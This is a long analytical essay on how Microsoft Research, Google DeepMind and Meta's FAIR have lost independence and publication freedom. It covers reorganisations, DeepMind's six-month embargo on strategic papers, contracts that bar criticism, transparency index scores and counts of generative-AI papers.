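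Researchers could not enforce any of this. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, John Langford (2026), who spent years at the lab, describes its "basic deal" as "do good work and good things happen". He thought it was a good deal, but it does not specify who decides which work is good or what happens when the company's plans change.

Doug Burger's career shows how research at the lab can reach a product. Before joining, he spent about seven years at a university building a "very crazy new processing chip", he says in Analyse Asia's *How Microsoft Research Balances Exploration and Impact Globally with Doug Burger*. Microsoft's profile, *Doug Burger*, describes what followed. From 2008 to 2018 he led research teams whose projects included Catapult, a system of reprogrammable chips that speeds up servers. Every server in Microsoft's cloud now contains hardware his team designed. In 2018 he and the team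 moved into the cloud business to help found its custom hardware division, and in 2023 he returned to run the core research labs. The lab thus paid for ten years of work before a product division took over the team, and few product managers would have waited that long for a success. A company profile will naturally pick a success, however.

Peter Lee, who ran the lab until Tsyganskiy took over, told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption*, that a researcher who disrupts the company's own products "actually harms our business". But he said the lab gets the blame if a competitor makes the discovery first. A separate lab helps at the start of such a project, because the manager whose product would suffer doesn't control the money. It helps much less at the end, when somebody has to persuade that manager to use the result.

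### The closure of 2014 and the merger of 2016

Good work did not save the lab's Silicon Valley branch, which Microsoft closed in September 2014 as part of a plan to cut up to 18,000 jobs across the company. Six months earlier Leslie Lamport, who worked there, had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Cynthia Dwork had also done much of her work there on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published statistics reveal about individuals.

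No product manager took over the branch's research, so the branch was not absorbed. A separate branch may even be easier to cut than a team inside a product group, because closing it doesn't delay a product launch.

In 2016 Microsoft moved the whole lab into a new AI and Research Group of more than 5,000 people, which also included the teams behind the Bing search engine and the Cortana voice assistant. Harry Shum, who had once run Microsoft Research Asia, led the group. For the first time, one executive below the chief executive was responsible for both the research and some of the products that might use it, much as Kavukcuoglu is at Google DeepMind today. After Shum left the company, Microsoft put Lee in charge of Microsoft Research and made Eric Horvitz, who had directed its labs, chief scientific officer, according to *Microsoft restructures the top of its research wing*.

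This history complicates the comparison of Microsoft Research with FAIR and DeepMind. Microsoft Research was partly absorbed in the Shum years, and the best period for comparison runs from his departure to the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's models and a second research organisation

During those years Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. Their agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, according to Fortune (2025). It also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. The agreement therefore limited what Microsoft's researchers could study, and greater independence within the company could not have lifted that limit.

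The company's inability to build the largest models may have protected the lab by accident. A company without a late, understaffed flagship model has less reason to take people from a research lab. Google and Meta had such models and moved researchers and computing power to them.

Microsoft then began to build a second research organisation. In a memo published by Microsoft in March 2024, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a new unit called Microsoft AI, for the Copilot assistant and "our other consumer AI products and research". He put Mustafa Suleyman in charge, who had co-founded DeepMind and later started the AI company Inflection. In November 2025, after Microsoft renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI, Suleyman formed a superintelligence team inside the unit. He said he wanted people with "more fundamental research capabilities", according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist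 Superintelligence" push* (2025). The team later recruited from the Allen Institute for AI, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who led work on the institute's open language model, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*.

So Microsoft was willing to pay for research on its most important AI problem, but put it outside Microsoft Research. In March 2026 Nadella took Copilot away from Suleyman to let him concentrate on building models, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec*. This reduced Suleyman's role as a product manager, but he was still responsible for delivering a particular line of models, which gave him much the same reasons to direct researchers as before.

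### The end of AI Frontiers

The creation of the superintelligence team affected Microsoft Research ten months later. In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people, from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI. Langford, one of its founders, says nobody asked for the group's consent.

He and several colleagues had started AI Frontiers in 2023 because they thought the lab's usual way of working had become too slow. After ChatGPT, a researcher working alone on a clever idea would probably finish late, and could not build comparison models strong enough to convince anyone that it worked. The group organised larger projects and shared its code with the rest of the lab. Langford knew of at least four separate attempts within Microsoft to build software for training models, wasted effort that a more centralised company might have avoided. Computing power was often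 very scarce. The freedom to choose a topic was therefore worth less than before, at least in this field.

EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) cites a Microsoft page, updated on 14 September, that says the lab has joined Microsoft AI and will continue its research on agents and models there. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, and they are the focus of the group's best-known projects, AutoGen and Fara. Langford, however, calls AI Frontiers "over". Both could be right if the work on agents continues but the more basic work on how to build and train models, which he and others did in New York, no longer has a place in the organization.

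Langford blames the former Inflection leaders of Microsoft AI, whose philosophy he calls "scaling, and aggressively not research". Scaling here means making models larger, which depends mainly on computing power and data. That philosophy fits poorly with Suleyman's advertisement for fundamental researchers, though a unit can hire excellent researchers and have them all work on scaling. Langford left in frustration, and he gives only his side of the dispute, but he concedes that the financial returns from scaling are far more predictable than those from research.

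The full-bandwidth transformer, one of his own projects, illustrates the disagreement. It changes the standard design of language models. In tests with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), it matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 50 per cent more text. A standard model would need about 600 billion tokens, or fragments of words, to match the new design trained on 400 billion. If each token costs the same to process, the new design cuts the cost of training by about a third.

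Suppose a company's next training run will cost $900 million and a large-scale test of the new design costs $60 million. The design would save $300 million if it worked at full size, so the test pays for itself if the chance of success is above 60 ÷ 300, or 20 per cent. A manager might well believe the chance is higher and still refuse, because a failed test delays the model and everybody will know who ordered it. Langford thinks the possible savings are larger. He cites experiments by the Chinese company ByteDance suggesting that a variant of the design might match a standard model of twice the size. He co-wrote the original paper, and results on small models do not always hold for large ones, but his complaint is reasonable if, as he says, he could not get his ideas seriously considered.

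The paper came out in August 2026, weeks before the move. Until then, researchers at Microsoft Research could evidently still publish a method that might make a competitor's models cheaper. This is good evidence that the lab kept publishing openly through the first years of intense competition after ChatGPT, although we can't tell from one group's papers how often managers refused permission elsewhere.

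Langford considered returning to Microsoft Research but decided against it. He thought that nothing he did there would reach a product, and he no longer trusted that good work would secure a group's place, because his own group had done good work and lost its place anyway. His first reason supports those who want researchers close to products, while his second is closer to the complaints from FAIR and DeepMind. He wanted his research to reach products without a product organisation choosing it for him, and by September 2026 Microsoft no longer offered him that.

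### Microsoft Research in 2026

The lab remains large. Burger's core labs have more than 700 researchers and engineers, so AI Frontiers was equivalent to about 7 per cent of their staff. In August 2026 Microsoft Research still listed mathematics, economics, ecology and the social sciences among its research areas. The list doesn't show how many people work on each, but a company that wanted only product research would have little reason to keep some of these areas.

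The lab's leadership is less settled. Tsyganskiy runs it while continuing as Microsoft's chief information security officer. Security is not a product group, so his appointment doesn't amount to absorption, but it does mean that the person who has to defend the research budget also has a demanding job at a company whose software hackers constantly target. Lee moved to a new unit called Microsoft Science, partly to have more time for technical work. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported on 1 October that he was leaving the company. According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, he had been there for 16 years and planned to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI.

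Microsoft moved the group whose skills were most useful for building its own models, while ecologists and economists stayed where they were. The economic model of directed research predicts this pattern.

### Microsoft's paper counts

Microsoft had more AI papers than Google, Meta or DeepMind in Cottier and colleagues' catalogue. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) took author affiliations directly from 20,549 papers at two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. They found 1,919 papers with authors from both companies and academic institutions. Microsoft Research Asia, based in Beijing, had 612 of these, the most of any company. Alibaba had 544, the rest of Microsoft 407, Meta 98 and Google 57.

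Yamauchi and Katsurai list the top five institutions for every second year. If a company is missing from a year's list, its total for that year can be no higher than the fifth-placed institution's.

| Year | Microsoft Research Asia | Rest of Microsoft | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 15 | 11 | 5 or fewer |
| 2013 | 13 | 10 | 5 or fewer |
| 2015 | 25 | 19 | 10 or fewer |
| 2017 | 34 | 24 | 11 or fewer |
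| 2019 | 80 | 36 or fewer | 90 |
| 2021 | 79 | 42 or fewer | 137 |
| 2023 | 101 | 54 or fewer | 61 |

Neither the closure of 2014 nor the merger of 2016 visibly reduced the lab's paper count at the two conferences. The Silicon Valley branch worked mostly on theory and computer systems, which these conferences rarely cover, so its closure could hardly have affected the count. The merger is a better test, because the group that Shum ran included AI researchers. But both conferences grew quickly after 2017, so a lab could double its papers without outpacing other labs. The rise from 79 to 101 papers between 2021 and 2023 is more impressive, since both conferences were smaller in 2023 than in 2021 and the proportion of joint papers had also fallen.

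The ranking of companies depends heavily on the choice of conferences. In Cottier and colleagues' broader data, Microsoft had about 1.4 times as many papers as Google without DeepMind, and Google had three times as many as Meta. At AAAI and IJCAI, Microsoft without its Asian lab had seven times as many joint papers as Google, and Meta had more than Google. Yamauchi and Katsurai left out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, where Google and Meta present much of their best-known work. Chinese universities and institutes are also very active at AAAI and IJCAI, and took eight of the top ten places for joint papers among academic institutions, so a Beijing lab with close links to Tsinghua and Peking universities was likely to do well. Yamauchi and Katsurai also excluded papers written entirely within a company.

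The figures must also overlap, because the ten leading companies' totals add up to 2,105, more than the 1,919 joint papers in the whole sample. A paper by people in Beijing and Redmond, for instance, could count once for each part of Microsoft.

In most years, an academic was the first author of about 80 per cent of joint papers, so many of these papers may reflect the university's interests as much as the company's. Yamauchi and Katsurai also trained a language model to tell the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers with no company authors. It was right 61 per cent of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time. The model would probably have done better if companies were pushing their university partners hard towards product work. But the test combined all companies, and it provides little evidence about research that Microsoft did alone.

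### DeepMind's autonomy under Google

DeepMind's founders asked for promises when they sold the lab to Google in 2014, and Google agreed to create an ethics board. The sale reportedly included an agreement giving the board control of any AGI DeepMind might build. The lab stayed in London under its own management. Smith reports that it operated largely independently until the reorganisations of 2023, with access to Google's money and computers and freedom to study topics such as robotics, safety and protein folding.

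The ethics board was the most formal of these protections, but it concerned a technology that did not exist yet, and it did not guarantee DeepMind a budget or give it a right to publish. Outsiders also had little chance to check how the board worked. *DeepMind and Google*, 1843 magazine's account of the two companies' contest for control, relied on 25 sources, most of them anonymous because they were not allowed to talk about the company. Hassabis refused several interview requests.

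DeepMind's founders wanted more independence from Google. According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, leaving the founders with far less independence than they had asked for.

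Mallaby (2026) reports Reid Hoffman's $1 billion pledge and the three years of work by lawyers and bankers in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis written with extensive access to him. The pledge shows that the founders were serious, but it gave them little power over Google, which owned the lab and could decline to sell. Five years after the talks failed, Suleyman, one of the two founders who recruited Hoffman, was running the unit that took AI Frontiers from Microsoft Research.

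### What DeepMind published meanwhile

The lab did some of its most famous research without legal independence, including work on three systems that were not obvious Google products. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) recall in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* that in 2016 its AlphaGo program became the first to beat a world champion at Go, and that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's structure. Between the two, according to Scientific American, DeepMind published a paper in the journal Science on AlphaZero, a system that played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human.

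Axios gives much of the credit to Google's money, which let DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research with less worry about revenue. The lab's publishing record fits this explanation better than the idea that its founders had won special protection, because the failure of the talks made little immediate difference. In March 2022, eleven months after the talks failed, DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper, which showed that a developer could get a better language model from the same computing power by training a smaller one on more text. Any competitor could use this finding at once. DeepMind had no right to publish it against Google's wishes, but Google apparently saw no reason to object. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and DeepMind tightened its publication rules after that.

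### Formal rights and goodwill

The two labs had quite different histories, but very little of what protected either of them was binding.

| Lab | Protection | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | Its own head | The chief executive's choice | Shared a head with product teams under Shum, and with company security since March 2026 |
| Microsoft Research | Freedom to choose and publish research | Policy and custom | Lasted for decades, but Microsoft moved AI Frontiers without its consent |
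| Microsoft Research | No competing project to build the largest models | A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI | The restriction ended in 2025 |
| DeepMind | Ethics board | An agreement with Google | Mostly Google executives under the 2021 plan |
| DeepMind | Its own management and open publication | Google's patience | Google merged the lab with Google Brain in 2023 and publication rules tightened |
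| DeepMind | Legal independence | Google's consent | Google refused |

The contract with OpenAI was binding, but it was meant to restrain Microsoft, and researchers had no say when the two companies changed it. The ethics board was a formal body, but its job was not to protect a publication agenda. Everything that affected a researcher's ordinary work, such as the choice of topic or permission to submit a paper, depended on managers who could change their minds.

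Goodwill can still last a long time. Microsoft Research has kept most of its staff outside the product groups for 35 years, and DeepMind was separate for nine years before the merger. Some of DeepMind's separation seems to have outlived the merger, since engineers told Fortune in August 2026 that they feared the "longstanding firewall" with Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*). Google disputed this. A separate division seems to work reasonably well as long as the parent company has no urgent use for the researchers, and many fields may never become urgent.

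It is less clear that legal independence would have served DeepMind better. Hoffman's $1 billion would have been a large sum for a research lab at the time, but OpenAI has projected losses of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios, or more than $1 billion a month. OpenAI has been testing advertisements as it tries to show investors it can earn enough. An independent DeepMind that wanted to keep building the strongest models would have needed similar amounts from customers or investors, and its researchers might have faced pressure to make products sooner than they did at Google.

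## Whether papers are withheld at Google and Meta

Google apparently saw no reason to stop DeepMind's Chinchilla paper in March 2022. But in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean told Google's research division to hold off sharing its work with outsiders. Dean told a quarterly meeting that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would release a paper only after turning the work into a product. Two people who knew about the meeting described the rule anonymously to The Washington Post, which broke the story that May. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes part of the Post's story.

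Dean's rule was harsh if taken literally. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in 2017. Google added BERT, a model based on it, to its search engine in 2019, according to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. If search was the first product to use the design, the rule would have delayed the paper by about two years. OpenAI, which built its first GPT model on the Transformer in 2018, would then have had to come up with the idea itself.

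Google can't have applied the rule literally for long, because it kept publishing work that no product used, such as its method for mapping neurons. Perhaps the rule covered only research that competitors could exploit, or managers made many exceptions.

The timing is evidence against absorption as the cause. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, two months after Dean's announcement, so Brain's researchers faced the restriction while they still had a separate lab. Dean tightened the rules, citing competition, even though he ran research rather than a product and so should have been keener to publish than a product leader.

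### The six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times described stricter publication rules at the merged lab. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before researchers could publish. Márquez adds that the embargo applied to generative AI papers that DeepMind considered "strategic".

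A lot depends on how managers interpret that word. A narrow reading would cover a new way to train Gemini, while a broad one could cover almost any paper about language models. Neither would obviously cover biology. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may turn out to be right, but the reported embargo gives little reason to expect that, since AlphaFold predicts protein structures and has little to do with Gemini.

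Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors and studies that showed Gemini's weaknesses against models such as GPT-4. The first kind raises the spillover problem that economists have measured in other industries. OpenAI learns nothing about building models from a paper that ranks Gemini below its own model, but it can use the result in its advertising. The people who sell Gemini have the most reason to stop such a paper, so this part of the report supports the absorption account more than the competition account.

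Withholding unfavourable comparisons also misleads people who read the published ones. Suppose researchers compare Gemini with a rival on ten tasks and each model wins five. If managers release all of Gemini's wins but only one of its losses, readers will see Gemini win five times out of six.

DeepMind acknowledged a change of policy but said it still shared a lot of research with the academic world, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. *Gemini Above All* traces the change to the merger, which came after Dean's announcement. Both dates could be right, since Dean's rule was for Google's own research division and DeepMind was still a separate lab in February 2023.

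Rohin Shah, a leader of DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team, gave a milder account two months before the Financial Times report. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, admitted that the company's bureaucracy sometimes tried to block things "for silly reasons", and said his team then took important cases to more senior people. He thought the main problem was delay, which was bearable because researchers could work on something else in the meantime. However, Shah was recruiting, and he was describing bureaucracy in general rather than paper review. Safety papers may also be easier to get approved than papers on training methods, because they do less to help a competitor build a better product. Still, Shah is a named manager describing his own team, while most of the complaints are anonymous.

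### The ChatGPT vulnerability paper

The most disputed case is a paper about a vulnerability in ChatGPT. A source told the Financial Times that DeepMind blocked it because publication might have seemed hostile. joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, a blogger's summary of the report, says DeepMind replied that it publishes research on security flaws under a policy of responsible disclosure. Under such a policy, researchers tell the affected company first and give it time to fix the flaw.

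The two sides may be describing the same events, since a paper held until OpenAI fixes a flaw can look blocked to its author. Unlike a block, a delay for responsible disclosure ends when the company fixes the flaw or a deadline passes. If the paper has since come out, DeepMind's explanation is probably right, but outsiders can't check without its title or authors.

Fear of retaliation might explain this case. Neither of the motives that the former scientists described does, since the paper would have embarrassed a competitor. If DeepMind publishes ChatGPT's flaws, OpenAI can publish Gemini's, so both companies may prefer an unspoken agreement not to publish. Such an agreement would leave their users worse off, because a competitor's security researchers are among the people best able to find these flaws. This is speculation about one paper, but it fits Nicholas Carlini's complaint that DeepMind's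 leaders did not share his belief in publishing such work by default.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* groups the paper with the unfavourable comparisons as research that DeepMind "held back". The phrase could mean that a paper came out six months late or never came out.

### Meta's extra review

Much later, in autumn 2025, Meta told FAIR that papers would need an additional review before publication, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* (2025). Two people described the change, and six said that some of FAIR's staff saw it as a new restriction on their freedom to share research. The staff had good reason to expect refusals, because Meta had also been pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time on sharing research that could help competitors. The reviewers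 could still approve every paper, however.

Meta's new publication rules bothered Yann LeCun so much that he told colleagues in September he should perhaps quit as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* mentions a second grievance, Meta's appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its Superintelligence Labs. LeCun left later that year, but because he had two complaints, his unhappiness is a poor measure of how strict the review was.

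Meta reorganized its lab before introducing the review, the reverse of the order at Google. It put FAIR under Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and introduced the review a few months later, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Google tightened its rules in 2023, but Meta was still praising FAIR's openness that December, which suggests that competition from OpenAI isn't enough on its own to make a lab restrict publication.

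Competition is a reasonable explanation for the review. Meta had less to lose in 2023, when it made its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away, but by 2025 it wanted to build the strongest models itself. However, the same executives decided to compete harder and to reorganise FAIR within the same few months, so it's unclear from the timing which decision led to the review.

### The rules in 2026

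Outsiders know Google's and Meta's rules on publishing papers mainly from what staff have told journalists, so any account of them in 2026 depends heavily on reports from earlier years.

| Lab | First reported | Rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research division | May 2023 | Papers wait until the work is in a product | Unclear, and Google plainly doesn't apply it to everything |
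| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Six-month embargo on strategic generative AI papers, and several approvals | Probably still in force |
| FAIR | Autumn 2025 | An additional review before publication | Uncertain |

DeepMind's rules are probably still in force, since the company defended them and no reversal has become public. Google promised in August 2026 that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy, but a lab can choose its own topics and still need permission to publish. Meta is harder to judge because it has reorganised its AI teams so often that the people who reviewed FAIR's papers in 2025 may no longer do so, and their successors could be stricter or more relaxed.

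### Delayed, refused or never started

Staff and journalists often say that a company is "withholding" research. This can mean that the company delays a paper, that it refuses to release it, or that researchers never do the work because they expect a refusal. Other scientists eventually get to read a delayed paper, and people inside the company can still use a refused one, but nobody benefits from research that was never done.

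Delaying papers, refusing them and deterring researchers from writing them are easy to confuse. Consider a hypothetical lab that finishes 10 papers a month, 3 of them strategic, and adopts one of three policies at the start of a year. Under the first, the lab delays every newly finished strategic paper by six months, so it releases 7 papers a month until July and 10 a month afterwards, or (6 × 7) + (6 × 10) = 102 in the first year. Under the second, the lab refuses to release half of the strategic papers, which leaves 8.5 a month, or 12 × 8.5 = 102 in the year. Under the third, researchers expect refusals, so they replace half of their strategic projects with the same number of papers on safer subjects.

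| What happens | Papers in year 1 | Papers in year 2 | Strategic papers in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 120 | 120 | 36 |
| Six-month delay | 102 | 120 | 36 |
| Half of strategic papers refused | 102 | 102 | 18 |
| Half of strategic projects never started | 120 | 120 | 18 |

After one year, a lab that delays papers looks exactly like one that refuses them. After two years, the delayed papers have caught up, while the lab whose researchers censor themselves has published as much as ever, only on different topics. The pattern would be less clear in a real lab, because people come and go and some delayed papers never appear. Researchers who wait six months may give up because a competitor has published the same result or the models they tested are out of date.

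The best evidence of a delay is usually in the paper itself. If a paper published in 2025 compares only models from early 2024, the experiments probably finished long before publication. One such paper proves little, since authors and journals can both be slow. But if the delay grew for DeepMind's generative AI papers and not for its biology papers, the embargo would be the likely cause.

The evidence so far that papers are withheld is testimony. ITdaily reports that DeepMind didn't allow some papers to come out at all, and that an anonymous witness told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer" for a researcher. Similar complaints from several people are more convincing than a complaint from one, but they don't show how many papers DeepMind refused. To show that a company refused a paper, somebody has to produce the manuscript, the reviewers' decision or an author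 willing to describe it. Co-authors at universities would be useful witnesses because the company doesn't pay their salaries. Selective refusal might also be detectable in published test results. If Gemini loses to its rivals much less often in DeepMind's papers than in independent tests of the same models, managers are probably stopping the bad results, or researchers are choosing tests that Gemini will win.

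Abandoned projects are the hardest to detect because they leave no evidence. According to Márquez, one current researcher could not picture DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. This is a prediction, not an example of DeepMind refusing to release a paper. A researcher who believes it might still do the work for Google's internal use, or might choose a subject that managers don't care about.

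DeepMind's own defence suggests that some projects do end this way. According to joshuaberkowitz.us, the company argued that the changes help researchers by making things clear early on. Researchers who learn at the start that they can't publish a project can avoid wasting a year on it, but then nobody outside the company will hear of it. Evidence of this effect would come from comparing what the same people work on before and after a rule changes, or from finding researchers who return to a subject as soon as they change employer. Even then, they may have dropped the subject because they had lost interest in it.

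### Contracts that bar criticism

A dispute at DeepMind in November 2026 was about what staff may say about Google rather than what they may publish. The Washington Post had seen a British employment contract with a non-disparagement clause, which bars an employee from criticising the company in public. The clause applied indefinitely after the employee left, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Two current employees told the Post anonymously that such clauses made it harder to warn the public about the risks of AI.

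The dispute began after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October because she objected to Google's growing involvement in military AI. Walker (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life* that she told the BBC she had decided to ignore the clause. British colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar wording. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, and some referred to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

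Google replied that it doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees and has internal channels for raising concerns. A spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google also removed the part that applies after employment from contracts for new staff. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) notes that existing contracts remained unchanged. The protesters want Google to amend those too. One employee argued that if Google can't enforce the clause, it must be meant to intimidate people.

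The employees have a point, since a company that never intends to use a clause loses nothing by deleting it. British law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, even after they leave, but Walker notes that this protection has conditions and doesn't cover every public criticism. An engineer who thinks Google is moving too fast may have no wrongdoing to report, and few people would want to test the law against Google's lawyers.

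This non-disparagement clause covers criticism even when it contains no secrets. The A.V. Club's headline incorrectly calls it an NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, which protects confidential information, such as how Google trained Gemini, whatever the motive of the person revealing it. Publication review applies to research that employees want to release while they work for the company. Removing the clause from every contract would therefore leave the embargo on papers in place, and DeepMind could end the embargo and still forbid Liguori to criticise its military work.

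The clause does affect the evidence about papers, though. Former employees are most likely to know about a refused manuscript and to feel free to talk about it. If some believe they have signed away the right to criticise Google for life, they will stay anonymous or silent. Carlini criticised DeepMind's leadership under his own name in 2025, so either the clause does not silence everybody or his contract didn't contain one. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers.

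### OpenAI's transparency score

If competition is closing these labs, companies that were never absorbed should have become less open too. OpenAI was never absorbed, and its score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 49 out of 100 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, rated 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models and how they build and distribute them. A company gets a point for each of the 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data and 9 on computing power and its environmental effects. The others cover the model itself, its release and its effects on users.

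The index scores companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, not on how many papers they publish. DeepMind could publish a hundred studies of protein structure without gaining a point, because none of them would describe Gemini. A paper on training methods would raise a company's score only if it disclosed information about the flagship model that the indicators cover. Companies can also make their disclosures in a report written for the index, so IBM could have earned its 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, without publishing any scientific papers that year.

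Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how openness about products differs from openness about research. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports the lawmakers' complaint that Google released the model to the public as a preview and published only a simplified six-page safety document three weeks later. They said this broke a commitment Google had made at an international summit. DeepMind defended its conduct. The delay concerned a document about a product and could have happened with or without an embargo on research papers.

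Even as a measure of openness about models, the index's scores are hard to compare across years. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025, so a company could lose points while still disclosing everything it had before. The average score fell from 58 to 40, but the 2025 group included newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

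How the team obtained its information also matters. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 some did not, so the team had to do its own search for the information.

| Company | Larger product organisation absorbed its lab | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Source of information in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | −6 | Company's report |
| Meta | Yes | −29 | Company's report |
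| OpenAI | No | −14 | Company's report |
| Anthropic | No | −5 | Index team's search |
| Mistral | No | −37 | Index team's search |

Google and Meta lost an average of 17.5 points, compared with 9.5 for OpenAI and Anthropic. A difference-in-differences analysis would attribute the extra 8 points to absorption. But adding Mistral, which is also independent, raises the independent companies' average loss to about 18.7 points, more than Google and Meta's. The estimate is weak evidence because adding one company changes its sign, particularly as some of Mistral's fall may be due to its missing report.

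Of the six companies that the index has rated every year, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. Meta reorganised its research lab repeatedly in those years, but no larger company absorbed OpenAI. Competition could explain both declines, though OpenAI's could also be due to its turn into a product company.

Microsoft is a better counterexample to the idea that competition alone stops a lab from publishing. In August 2026 it published the full-bandwidth transformer paper, which DeepMind would very probably have called strategic. Microsoft faced the same competitors as DeepMind, although it had less of its own to protect after years of relying on OpenAI's models.

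## What publication counts show about volume, topics and safety

Counts of everything a lab publishes are more informative about its researchers' freedom to publish than a single strategic paper from Microsoft or a single blocked paper at DeepMind would be. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about text-generating models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The study classifies 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

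Both totals use whole counting. Most of the study's other figures, including those for individual labs, use fractional counting, which reduces the companies' total by 40 per cent.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers, whole counting | 2,540 | 6,899 |
| Safety and reliability papers, whole counting | 383 | 795 |
| All generative AI papers, fractional counting | 1,527 | 3,578 |
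| Safety and reliability papers, fractional counting | 255 | 438 |

Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, so trends in the combined count mostly reflect Google's output. Microsoft has 369, Meta and OpenAI have 64 each, and Anthropic has 62.

### Fewer papers in 2024

Strauss and colleagues plotted each institution's papers by year and saw some evidence of a general fall between 2023 and 2024. They give no percentage, but the fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, in both absolute and relative terms. It fits both of the explanations they suggest, which are that Google DeepMind may be keeping research from competitors (the competition account) and that it has changed from a pure research lab into the home of Gemini (the absorption account).

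Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also had notably fewer papers in 2024, although none of them had been merged with a product team. AI research was growing at the time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted 10,736 papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2023 and 14,513 in 2024. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found that the number of papers on generative AI at the top conferences grew from roughly 900 in 2022 to 9,000 in 2025. Three strong computer science departments are unlikely to have lost interest in language models during this period. Part of the fall is probably due to missing data, because Strauss and colleagues relied largely on OpenAlex, which may not have caught up with the papers of late 2024.

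Slow indexing could explain why counts fell everywhere, but not why Google DeepMind's fell most steeply. The merger might have caused that simply by changing the lab's name. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex by institutions' identification codes. From April 2023 researchers began to list their employer as "Google DeepMind", and any paper that OpenAlex failed to match to an existing code would have dropped out of the count. OpenAlex had already missed many DeepMind papers under the old name. Searching the affiliations for the word "DeepMind" would help to show how much of the fall is real.

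The study also treats Google and DeepMind as one institution. This avoids an artificial jump at the merger, but it hides whether the fall came from the old DeepMind, from Google Brain or from the researchers who stayed outside the merger. Cottier and colleagues kept DeepMind separate because of its "significant operational independence", but their data stop less than two months after the merger. DeepMind had only 7 per cent of the combined papers in those data, though its share of papers on language models may well have been larger. Even at a 20 per cent share, halving DeepMind's output would have reduced the combined total by only a tenth.

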